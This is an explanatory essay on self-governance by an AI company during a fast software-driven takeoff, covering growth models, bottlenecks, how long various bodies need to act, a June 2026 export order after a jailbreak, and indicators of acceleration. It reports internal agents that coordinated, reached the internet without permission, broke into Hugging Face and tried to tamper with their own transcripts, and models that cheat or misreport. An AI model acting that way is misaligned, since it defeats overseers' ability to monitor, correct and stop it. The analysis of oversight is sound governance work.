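# How an AI company can govern itself during a fast, software-driven takeoff

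## What a software-only takeoff is and why it could happen inside one company

A takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability at AI research to far beyond it. In a software-only takeoff, which many writers call a software intelligence explosion, the gains come from better algorithms, data and code on existing chips. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His idea has become a practical matter because the leading AI companies now aim to automate their own research and have already handed much of the daily work to their models.

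AI research is fully automated when AI systems can do every task in AI research and development without human labour. A company would reach this point through internal deployment, which means using a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the model is ever released. The company could make a lot of progress towards full automation before anyone outside noticed, so many of the important decisions might fall to its own staff, safety teams, executives and board. The faster the process runs, the less time they would have to make those decisions.

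### The feedback loop

A company with a fixed stock of chips and a model that does AI research as well as its own researchers could run many copies of that model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper whose co-authors include senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, estimates that OpenAI could run the equivalent of some 20 million researchers, while frontier companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day and that a model spends about 500,000 tokens on a task that fills a researcher's working day. Allowing a factor of ten either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate also assumes that expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's, and that the company uses all of its capacity for running models on research.

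The copies then look for improvements, such as a training method that needs less compute, better training data, or better scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it tools and splits up its tasks). Each improvement lets the same chips run more copies, or more capable ones. The larger or more capable workforce finds the next improvements sooner, and the cycle repeats.

Better chips run better chip-design tools, so chips also improve in a loop, but a slow one, because each new design depends on manufacturing and construction that take years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares the time different loops need: decades for a successor to the machines that print today's finest chips, months for a better way of training a model from scratch, and seconds for a redesigned scaffold. The day an improved model is ready, a company can use it to develop the next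 one. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion had mostly pointed to the slowness of hardware, so *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, set hardware aside and examined whether software could sustain the loop alone. Forethought estimated that language-model efficiency had recently been doubling about every six months, with human researchers doing the work.

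### How fast the loop would run

Let S be the efficiency of AI software and K the total research effort that has gone into it so far. In the usual model, S = K^r. The exponent r, called the returns to research effort, is the number of times S doubles each time K doubles. Once AI research is fully automated, the researchers are software, so K grows at a rate proportional to S.

To double S, the company must multiply K by 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. The workforce supplying that effort is twice as large, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress slows, while if r is above 1, each takes less time.

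If r = 1.5 and the first doubling takes four months, which is close to the recent pace under human researchers, each later doubling takes about 79% as long as the one before. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take about 17.5 months. The first three take 9.7 of those months and the last three take 1.9. A board that meets every quarter would meet three times during the first three doublings and perhaps not at all during the last three.

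The example leaves out the important fact that a thousand researchers working at once duplicate each other's work and wait for each other, so they get less than a thousand times as much done as one. To account for this, Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, add an exponent, p, which changes the ratio between doublings to 2^(p(1/r − 1)). The simple model is the case p = 1, and their median assumptions imply a p of about 0.3.

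| Case (first doubling 4 months) | First three doublings | Last three of ten | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.7, p = 1 | 17 months | 133 months | 214 months |
| r = 1, any p | 12 months | 12 months | 40 months |
| r = 1.5, p = 1 | 9.7 months | 1.9 months | 17.5 months |
| r = 1.5, p = 0.3 | 11.2 months | 6.9 months | 30 months |

With the same r, the last three doublings might take about eight weeks or about seven months, depending on how well AI researchers work in parallel. Nobody has measured how well they do this at close to the relevant scale.

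The most cited estimates of r come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared the growth of research effort with the growth of efficiency in three subfields of AI. Chan and colleagues report the central values as ranging from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last is entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting the people who published in each subfield, which misses ideas borrowed from neighbouring subfields.

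Chan and colleagues use the averages of these estimates to calculate that progress would become ten times faster in about 17 months, so that a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks. Their exponent on research labour, 1.40, is odd because it means that doubling the researchers more than doubles their output. Ord gives 1 as the upper limit in the standard model, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Capping the exponent at 1 and keeping the same r lengthens the 17 months to about 23, which is still fast.

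Davidson and Houlden put probability distributions on the unknowns and simulated the loop many times, holding chips constant. They start from AI that could replace each researcher in a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume that these systems immediately speed up software progress by a factor between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. They draw r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Software can then improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before it reaches a ceiling, and r falls towards zero along the way.

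On these assumptions, they estimate about a 60% chance that the takeoff compresses more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten. The chances of compressing the same amounts into four months are about 40% and 10%. A year of progress here means a year of total AI progress at recent rates. They attribute half of recent progress to growing compute, so matching three years of total progress through software alone takes six years' worth of software gains.

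This forecast relies heavily on judgement, which matters for a company's own arrangements. The median r starts at 1.4, an estimate from computer vision. Davidson and Houlden double it because more efficient training also makes more capable models possible, then raise it to 4 to account for gains made after the main training run. They lower it to 3 because compute for experiments stops growing in this scenario, to 1.7 because past researchers kept getting larger machines that offered new easy gains, and to 1.2 because returns worsen as software matures. Removing only the first doubling would put the median below 1. They say they put little faith in the specific numbers.

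The other is that they assume nobody stops to understand a result, test for safety or take legal advice, so the 60% is a forecast for a company that lets the loop run.

### What could slow it

The value of r already accounts for diminishing returns, and the evidence suggests, but does not establish, that progress would accelerate. Existing estimates come from years when compute grew very fast, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from the added chips. If so, the true r would be lower when the stock of compute is fixed. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including those would raise r.

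Compute is the friction that could change the answer most. Researchers, human or AI, need chips to test ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether more thinking can substitute for more experiments. If it can't, a fixed stock of chips limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An intelligence explosion would then happen only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, and in that case human researchers could have set one off without AI.

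They fitted their model to 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When they counted compute in raw units, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, well above the threshold of 1, which means that thinking replaces experiments easily. When they instead counted the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, the elasticity was about zero, which means that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. So whether thinking can replace experiments depends largely on whether experiments must grow as models grow. Existing methods for extrapolating from small models suggest that experiments need not grow in full proportion, though small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at the largest scale.

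The data can't distinguish between the two. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments used 90% of research and development compute and final training runs used 10%, which is a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three.

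In a middle case, thinking and compute partially replace each other, and each counts according to its share of costs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Applying that share would cut r to a third of its value and bring all three of Ho and Whitfill's central values below 1. Davidson and Houlden cut theirs by only a quarter, arguing that growing compute never gave researchers many more full-scale experiments, because the size of a full-scale experiment grew too. If the larger cut is right, full automation brings a one-off jump in speed that then fades, though that could still mean a very hard year for a company's overseers.

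Data is also a limit, because the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress past 2028, according to Chan and colleagues. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by letting a model make attempts and learn from the ones that pass an automatic check. Much of AI research suits this method, since an agent can change the training code, run it and see whether the result improved.

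In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues against the usual picture of takeoff. Systems get good at what they can practise, but for most jobs there is plenty of writing about the work and hardly any record of the work itself. Training on that writing is like learning chess from the commentary without seeing the moves, and more efficient learning doesn't help where the data doesn't exist. Reed argues that a company can't simulate the missing data either, because much of what makes a product or a strategy good depends on other people's preferences, which appear only when those people act. An isolated company that improved its models against its own tests would get better at the tests, but general ability would require slow and expensive contact with the outside world. Reed concludes that policymakers' attention to internal deployment may be misplaced.

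This argument is a good reason to doubt that a company will emerge from a year of private research with a machine that excels at everything. It is weaker against a takeoff as seen from inside the company. Cunningham and colleagues model a "narrow" ability that feeds back into AI research and a "broad" one that affects the economy, and in their model the feedback loop needs only the narrow one. A narrow acceleration would probably include programming and mathematics, and perhaps computer intrusion. A system far better than its overseers at writing and breaking software would be hard to govern even if it were bad at other work, such as running a shop.

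Some research tasks may resist automation. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and had the papers' authors grade the work. The agents managed the engineering, but they did not notice when an approach had failed and did not start over.

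Anthropic's own evidence is more favourable, and shows that the gap in judgement between models and its researchers was narrowing but still wide. *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which models were asked for a better next step at 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had taken a wrong turn. A separate model, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

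A few tasks that are hard to automate can limit overall progress. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI can improve only one of them, even eliminating that process's cost would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the unimproved part dominates. Human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic because its models write code faster than people can review it. In theory, AI-driven progress could overcome such bottlenecks if automation spreads to the remaining tasks fast enough, but nobody has data on which tasks will resist automation.

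Finally, training takes time. A large run can last three months or more, and adding researchers doesn't make it finish sooner once it has started. Ord calls the time needed to go once round the loop the generation time. He proves that progress can head for infinity at a fixed date, as it does in the simple model when r is above 1, only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, which it almost certainly won't. He thinks it more likely that growth will accelerate while automation shortens the loop, settle at a very fast but steady exponential rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and level off later. Companies can partly avoid the wait by improving an existing model after its main training run, or by using efficiency gains to shorten the runs.

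A long generation time doesn't necessarily mean slow progress, because each generation could bring a larger gain than the last. But it does change the kind of problem a company would face. With three months between models, the company would have three months to examine the current one, then a single decision to make about a much bigger step.

There is no decisive evidence for any of these frictions. Two of the economists on the Cunningham paper wrote in a note for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

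### How far automation had gone by late 2026

By May 2026 Anthropic's models were writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a few per cent in early 2025. Chan and colleagues also cite Anthropic figures showing that its AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. OpenAI and Google report that AI assists with nearly all of their technical work. The best systems finish research tasks that take human experts hours to days, though they still sometimes cheat, disobey or misreport what they did.

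This is far from full automation, and the loop was probably not yet self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each one-point gain on a common index of AI capability raised research productivity by at least 15%. The figure has been about 9% since coding agents launched, and it has been rising. The calculation is too rough to offer much reassurance about next year. Salvaggio, a sceptic, also reports METR's November estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved about twice as fast over the past year as before. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that he saw a greater than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

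### Why companies use their newest models internally first

An AI company's staff can start using a new model while their colleagues are still testing it and preparing it for customers. Anthropic's chart of code output, for example, marks both the date employees got access to a model named Mythos Preview and the later date of its release. In a March 2026 poll about the model, which 130 members of Anthropic's research teams answered, the median respondent reported about four times the output they would have had without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

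AI research is also the work a company's models are best prepared to do. It happens on computers and has many clear measures of success, and nobody has better records of it than the company. The company benefits greatly from automating it, because faster research improves every later product. Releasing a model publicly, however, lets competitors study and use it. The case for holding a model back would get stronger in a takeoff, because a three-month lead is a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. The company would also have more reason to use its chips to run AI researchers instead of serving customers, since the researchers' work would become more valuable with each round of improvement.

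Everything the loop needs is therefore already in one place: the chips, the newest model, the training code and the people who know how to use them. The signals outsiders usually watch might barely change. A company would not need to buy a chip or build a data centre to make its software a thousand times more efficient, and Forethought points out that most proposals for governing AI have relied on tracking computer hardware. Existing reporting rules cover internal research use poorly. Public releases would also be a poor guide to the company's progress. Suppose, in the worked case with r at 1.5, that the company releases each model three months after its staff begin to use it. During the first doubling, the public's software would be less than one doubling behind the company's. By the tenth, it would be four doublings behind, or one-sixteenth as efficient.

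## Working out who can act in time

Late in a takeoff, a company's internal models could be many times as efficient as anything the public can use. Officials, journalists and outside researchers would be judging the public models, and they might be too slow even if they had access to the internal ones. That suggests the company's own decisions would be the ones that change what happens, regardless of who is legally responsible.

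The window for action runs from when a takeoff first becomes detectable to the point after which human decisions no longer change its course. The window might close because a system has got out of its operators' control, or because one company has pulled so far ahead that nobody can check it. A body's decision cycle is the time it needs to learn of a development, decide what to do and put the decision into effect. The body can act in time only if this cycle fits inside the window.

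The argument for the company has five premises:

1. The takeoff is short, so the window is too.
2. It happens on one company's computers.
3. Outsiders have no current information about it.
4. Outsiders' decision cycles are longer than the window.
5. People inside the company have both the information and the means to stop.

If all five hold, the company decides by default, even if all it does is carry on.

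Nobody can know in advance whether the first premise is true, and Davidson and Houlden's forecast allows for both fast and slow takeoffs. Chan and colleagues add that AI could become superhuman at hacking and mathematics long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society longer to respond. But the usable time can be much shorter than the takeoff. If people recognised the onset only after three doublings in the 17.5-month case, they would have less than eight months left. A company therefore has to plan for response times of several lengths.

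### How long each body needs

The table assumes that someone tells each body about the problem on the first day. The figure for the emergency government order comes from a real case in June 2026. The others are rough estimates of how long these bodies normally take, and a determined legislature or a well-practiced board could act faster.

| Route | Decision cycle | 36 months | 12 months | 3 months | 2 weeks |
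|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | 1 to 3 years | Probably once | Only in a crisis | No | No |
| Rule-making | 1 to 2 years | Yes | Barely | No | No |
| Scheduled board meeting (quarterly) | Up to 3 months | Yes | Yes | Once | Unlikely |
| Incident report, then official action | 2 to 8 weeks | Yes | Yes | At least once | No |
| Safety review | 1 to 4 weeks | Yes | Yes | A few times | Once, if short |
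| Emergency board meeting | 1 to 5 days | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency government order | Under 2 days | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer revoking access | Minutes to hours | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Legislators can propose a law quickly, but passing one takes longer. Two members of the US Congress introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in the same week that news broke of an OpenAI model escaping its test environment, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely, but it had not become law by mid-June, when the law professor Alan Rozenshtein discussed it in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

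US rule-making is slow because agencies normally have to publish a draft, take comments and answer them. Some legal scholars want Congress to exempt regulators of AI models from these steps, but officials would still need time to work out what they want. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave national security officials 60 days to develop a benchmarking process for a voluntary review of frontier models (*When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, by the law firm Spencer Fane). The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August (*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Center for American Progress). It was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

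How much incident reporting helps depends on the deadline and on what officials do next. California's law allows 15 days for most reports, so a company could obey it and still file after a two-week window had closed. A board that meets quarterly has only about a 15% chance of meeting in any given two weeks.

A decision can also be made in time but already be out of date. In the 17.5-month case, a three-week safety review would take less than a fifth as long as the first doubling but longer than the tenth. By the time the reviewers finished, the company could have software twice as efficient as the version they had examined.

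### The export-control order of June 2026

The emergency order is the main reason to doubt the fourth premise. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a model called Fable 5, with safeguards meant to stop people using it for hacking. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, and told Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports instead that Jassy called the Treasury Secretary to raise his concerns. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.

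Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the timings, which came from an Anthropic source. At 1 p.m. Eastern time, the government called and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, without explaining the threat. Anthropic did not comply. At 5:21 p.m. it received a Commerce Department letter barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using either model, wherever they were. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

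The government removed the product less than two days after hearing about a problem. Commerce could act this quickly because it used an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs an export licence, which takes effect immediately. Rozenshtein notes that Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had previously enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

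Undoing the order took much longer. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. At that speed, a government could give one order in a two-week window but would not have time to correct it.

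The episode also complicates the third premise, because the government already knew a good deal about Fable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company worked with the US government and others for weeks before the launch to test the safeguards. Anthropic also says the government explicitly approved the release. Yet the officials who issued the order seem to have acted only when other companies called them. So even when a testing office knows a model well, the people with the power to stop it may not have that knowledge.

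### Whether an order would work on an unreleased model

Officials would have to hear about an internal model before they could act on it. In June, they heard about a model only after a product launch, testing by an outside company, Amazon, and a telephone call. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect developers to use a growing number of their most advanced systems only internally, possibly for as long as those systems are in service. Amazon could not test such systems, so officials would not hear about them in the same way.

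Existing arrangements would help only a little. Anthropic has an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, for testing before deployment, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). But the government has so far intervened over releases. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI agreed under government pressure to release its new GPT-5.6 models at first only to organisations that officials had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). After the summer's containment failures, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that voluntary company reports had proved insufficient and called for greater visibility into internal deployments.

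If officials did find out, the June method would have a better legal basis but less effect. Lawyers doubt that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, because the user never receives the weights, the numbers that make up the model. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving staff direct access to the weights probably does count as a release of technology, which the rules treat as an export to the person's home country.

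But a control on weights would apply only to employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the June order shut the models down for everyone because Anthropic had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time. An employer can easily check the nationality of its staff, so it could exclude the researchers covered by the control and carry on with the rest, along with the AI systems that would be doing most of the research by then. Rozenshtein points out that such a control might also exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem.

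Compliance would also be harder to check. Anyone with an account could see that Fable was gone, but an outsider could not easily tell whether a model was still running on a research cluster.

Officials could try a broader order to halt internal research, but they would need a legal power that allowed it. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that courts would immediately frustrate a mandatory permit system that had no statute behind it. Even so, a legally weak order can have most of its effect before a judge rules on it. The lawsuit that the Harvard Law Review essay mentions came on 23 June, 11 days after the June order took effect, and most of the order stayed in force until Commerce itself lifted it on 30 June. Anthropic objected to the order but complied with it.

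An emergency order could therefore probably slow an internal takeoff if officials knew the takeoff was happening and the company obeyed. But the order Commerce sent in June would not have stopped one.

### Several companies at once

Whether the takeoff happens at one company depends partly on how long it lasts. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by four months, and the gaps between the leading closed developers are probably smaller. The leader would most likely be alone in a two-week takeoff, but several companies could reach the same stage during a 12-month one, and each could stop only its own work. A company that paused for six months might just hand the lead to a rival with worse safeguards.

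If several companies were in a takeoff, only a government or an agreement that the companies could verify would cover them all. Commerce wrote to one company in June and could write to five in about the same time, but it is less certain that it would treat them equally. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power to slow AI research could let a government hold back every company except one it favoured.

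The company may not own its computers either. Amazon is both a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power. A cloud provider could presumably cut off a customer within hours, so it could stop a takeoff from outside the company if it knew what the customer was running. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments work with data-centre operators and AI companies on ways to pause particular AI research jobs, but this is still a proposal.

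### What insiders know and can stop

The fifth premise depends on the people who run a model knowing what it is doing. In July 2026, OpenAI's staff apparently didn't know what their own agents were doing. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI had about 1,200 internal agents working on hacking tests, each supposedly isolated from the others. The agents coordinated through an improvised message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own work.

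The models involved operated unchecked on the internet for four days, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). That is more than a quarter of a two-week window. Lieu is a sponsor of the kill-switch bill, so he has a reason to stress the failure, but he drew on the companies' disclosures.

The incident shows that the bottom row of the table leaves out the time it takes to notice a problem. An engineer can revoke a model's access within minutes of someone noticing, but noticing may take days. The row for emergency orders has the same flaw. The company can learn of a problem sooner than the government, but only if somebody is watching the right systems. It could lose that advantage entirely if agents were tampering with the records people use to monitor them.

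An engineer who can technically shut down a training run may not have stop authority, the recognised power to do so without first getting an executive's consent. If the engineer has to ask, the shutdown must wait for the executive's decision. And revoking an AI system's access to the company's computers works only if the system depends on them. Chan and colleagues worry that more capable systems might keep running elsewhere, in networks that are hard to contain.

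Who can act for the company therefore depends on how much time it has. The board, the executives and the safety teams can all take part in a 12-month window. If the window is two weeks, the decisions might fall to one executive and whoever is on call, and a board that expected to supervise them would learn of those decisions only afterwards.

### Who can decide and who should

An institution is legitimate if it has the right to decide for the people affected, and competent if it is likely to decide well. An institution can be operative without being legitimate or competent. The Commerce Department was operative in June, but people disputed both its right to act and its judgement.

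The legal basis was odd. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users from countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to all foreign nationals. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the system arbitrary and suggested that the real motive was the administration's long feud with Anthropic. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

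Accounts differ on whether officials judged the jailbreak correctly. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that it could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic answered that the jailbreak had exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The Decoder reports that Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told reporters that Amazon had described a technique defenders use. Commerce's later withdrawal of the controls doesn't settle the dispute. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce as referring to the risks "now presented" by the models, which is consistent with either a serious flaw that Anthropic had repaired or a minor one that officials had misjudged.

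A company has a weaker claim to legitimacy than an elected government, even if the government is acting on doubtful authority. Most of the people affected by a takeoff have no say in who runs the company, and its executives and shareholders would gain from continuing. The company probably understands its own models better than anyone else does, which is an advantage, but OpenAI's understanding of its models did not prevent the July breakout.

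The operative-institution argument is therefore a forecast of who will decide, and it does not justify excluding everyone else. Executives can help make the forecast come true because they control much of the information that outsiders lack. If a company tells officials nothing and then says that only it can act in time, it is partly responsible for their inability to do so. Governments can make the forecast less likely to come true by building the capacity to respond before they need it. Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock discuss the case for doing this in *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (2026).

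### When the claim holds

In a 36-month window, the claim is false. Legislatures and regulators would have time to act, other companies would probably be close behind, and information would leak even if nobody reported it.

In a 12-month window the company would act first, but others could still overrule it. An informed government could issue several emergency orders and revise them, and a legislature that treated the matter as a crisis might pass a law. The company's decisions would be final only if it kept outsiders uninformed for most of the year, or if officials had no power over its internal use of AI and did nothing to get that power.

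The claim is most convincing for a takeoff lasting around three months. Legislation and ordinary rule-making are too slow, and a government that starts with no knowledge of the company's internal models could easily spend a month finding out what is happening. The company would be the institution able to act in time, unless officials already had both current information and legal power over internal research. In late 2026 they seem to have had neither in a reliable form.

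If there are only two weeks to respond, only a handful of people can act in time, and only if they notice the problem in the first few days. They include the board members if the board can meet at short notice and someone tells it honestly what is happening.

If the window is shorter still, there may be no human institution that can act in time. Davidson and Houlden's scenario starts with AI systems that do research and think 30 times as fast as people. While directors waited two days for an emergency meeting, each system could do two months' worth of thinking. Only limits that people had set beforehand, such as an automatic halt, could still have an effect.

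All these windows start on the day the onset becomes detectable. A company that takes nine months to recognise a 12-month window has three months left and can no longer get most of the outside help available at the start.

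## Noticing that a takeoff has started

A takeoff will probably have no obvious first day. A company's staff can notice that their models are improving faster than they used to. They then have to work out whether AI is the cause, or whether the company has hired more people, bought more chips or had a few good months.

### What a company can measure

The share of work that AI does is the easiest indicator to measure. For code, that share is already above 80% at Anthropic, so it has little room left to rise. Once it reaches 95%, even a tenfold speed-up can add only five points. The share of research that AI leads is more informative for now, since it was still about a quarter at Anthropic in August. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated this share and projected that AI would lead the company's research by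 mid-2027. But neither share measures how much faster a company is progressing. AI could lead half of all projects without changing the pace if progress depended on the half that people still led.

Code volume has no ceiling, but it can overstate productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa tried to estimate what the increase implies for research. He used a Cobb-Douglas model, a standard economic formula in which two kinds of work can partly replace each other. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, eight times as much code means 8^0.5, or 2.83, times as much research. If coding had taken a third of the time, the formula would give 2 times as much.

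Kwa's figure rests on the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with his modelling. If coding can't replace other work at all, even free, instant code would at most double the output of someone who used to spend half the day coding, and much of the eightfold increase would be surplus. One reader of Kwa's note described a similar case, in which a team tests more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often.

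Companies can also ask staff how much faster AI makes them, but the answers are hard to trust. In a trial in early 2025, METR found that AI made programmers' tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR (2026) has since had trouble repeating the measurement. It cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it can't reliably time a task when a developer has several AI agents running at once. METR believes that AI now speeds developers up more than it did, but considers its newer data very weak evidence of how large the speedup is.

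Estimates of how much AI raises productivity depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Anthropic's March poll produced the fourfold figure mentioned earlier, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), staff were voting with emoji in informal Slack polls by October, and the average answer was about 12.

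A twelvefold speed-up for staff could still be consistent with a much smaller one for the company. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the assumption that a company's models are improving twice as fast overall and works backwards:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total.
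2. Software research needs experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments doesn't speed up, labour must speed up by the square of that, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after some months of it the speed-up must be larger still, perhaps 10 times.

Each step relies on judgement, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain. Still, the calculation shows why a company should never put "12 times" and "2 times" on the same chart without saying what each measures.

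Algorithmic efficiency, which corresponds to S in the takeoff model, is closer to what matters. It is the compute a company once needed to reach a given level of capability, divided by the compute it needs now. METR recommended in May that Anthropic report it, because it could give earlier warning than surveys of what models can do. But a company has to run comparisons to measure it, and a method that saves compute in small models might not do so in large ones. An estimate that covers only the main training run will also miss any improvements staff make afterwards.

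The last indicator is the slope of a capability index. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. Plotting scores against dates shows whether models are improving faster than before. The plot must include unreleased models, each dated from when most staff could use it. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at the Mythos generation, and otherwise no change of pace. That interpretation is much less plausible when the internal models are included.

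A general capability index may barely move when a company specialises a model for research, so it can miss the skills that drive a takeoff. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the AECI. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* equates that gap to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

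Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic reported in August that its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered improvements. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

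These problems seem to affect trends less than levels. METR also publishes "time horizons", which measure a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete take humans. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about those human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. So a company should be more willing to act on a change in the trend's slope than on a model reaching some absolute score, although the analysis couldn't rule out one bias that would also affect the slope.

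### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure acceleration from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They conducted about fifteen staff interviews and studied Anthropic's records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not test the unreleased models themselves.

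Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, whose answers can be checked. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The part of the evidence that METR could publish is mostly the AECI:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
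|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval of the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

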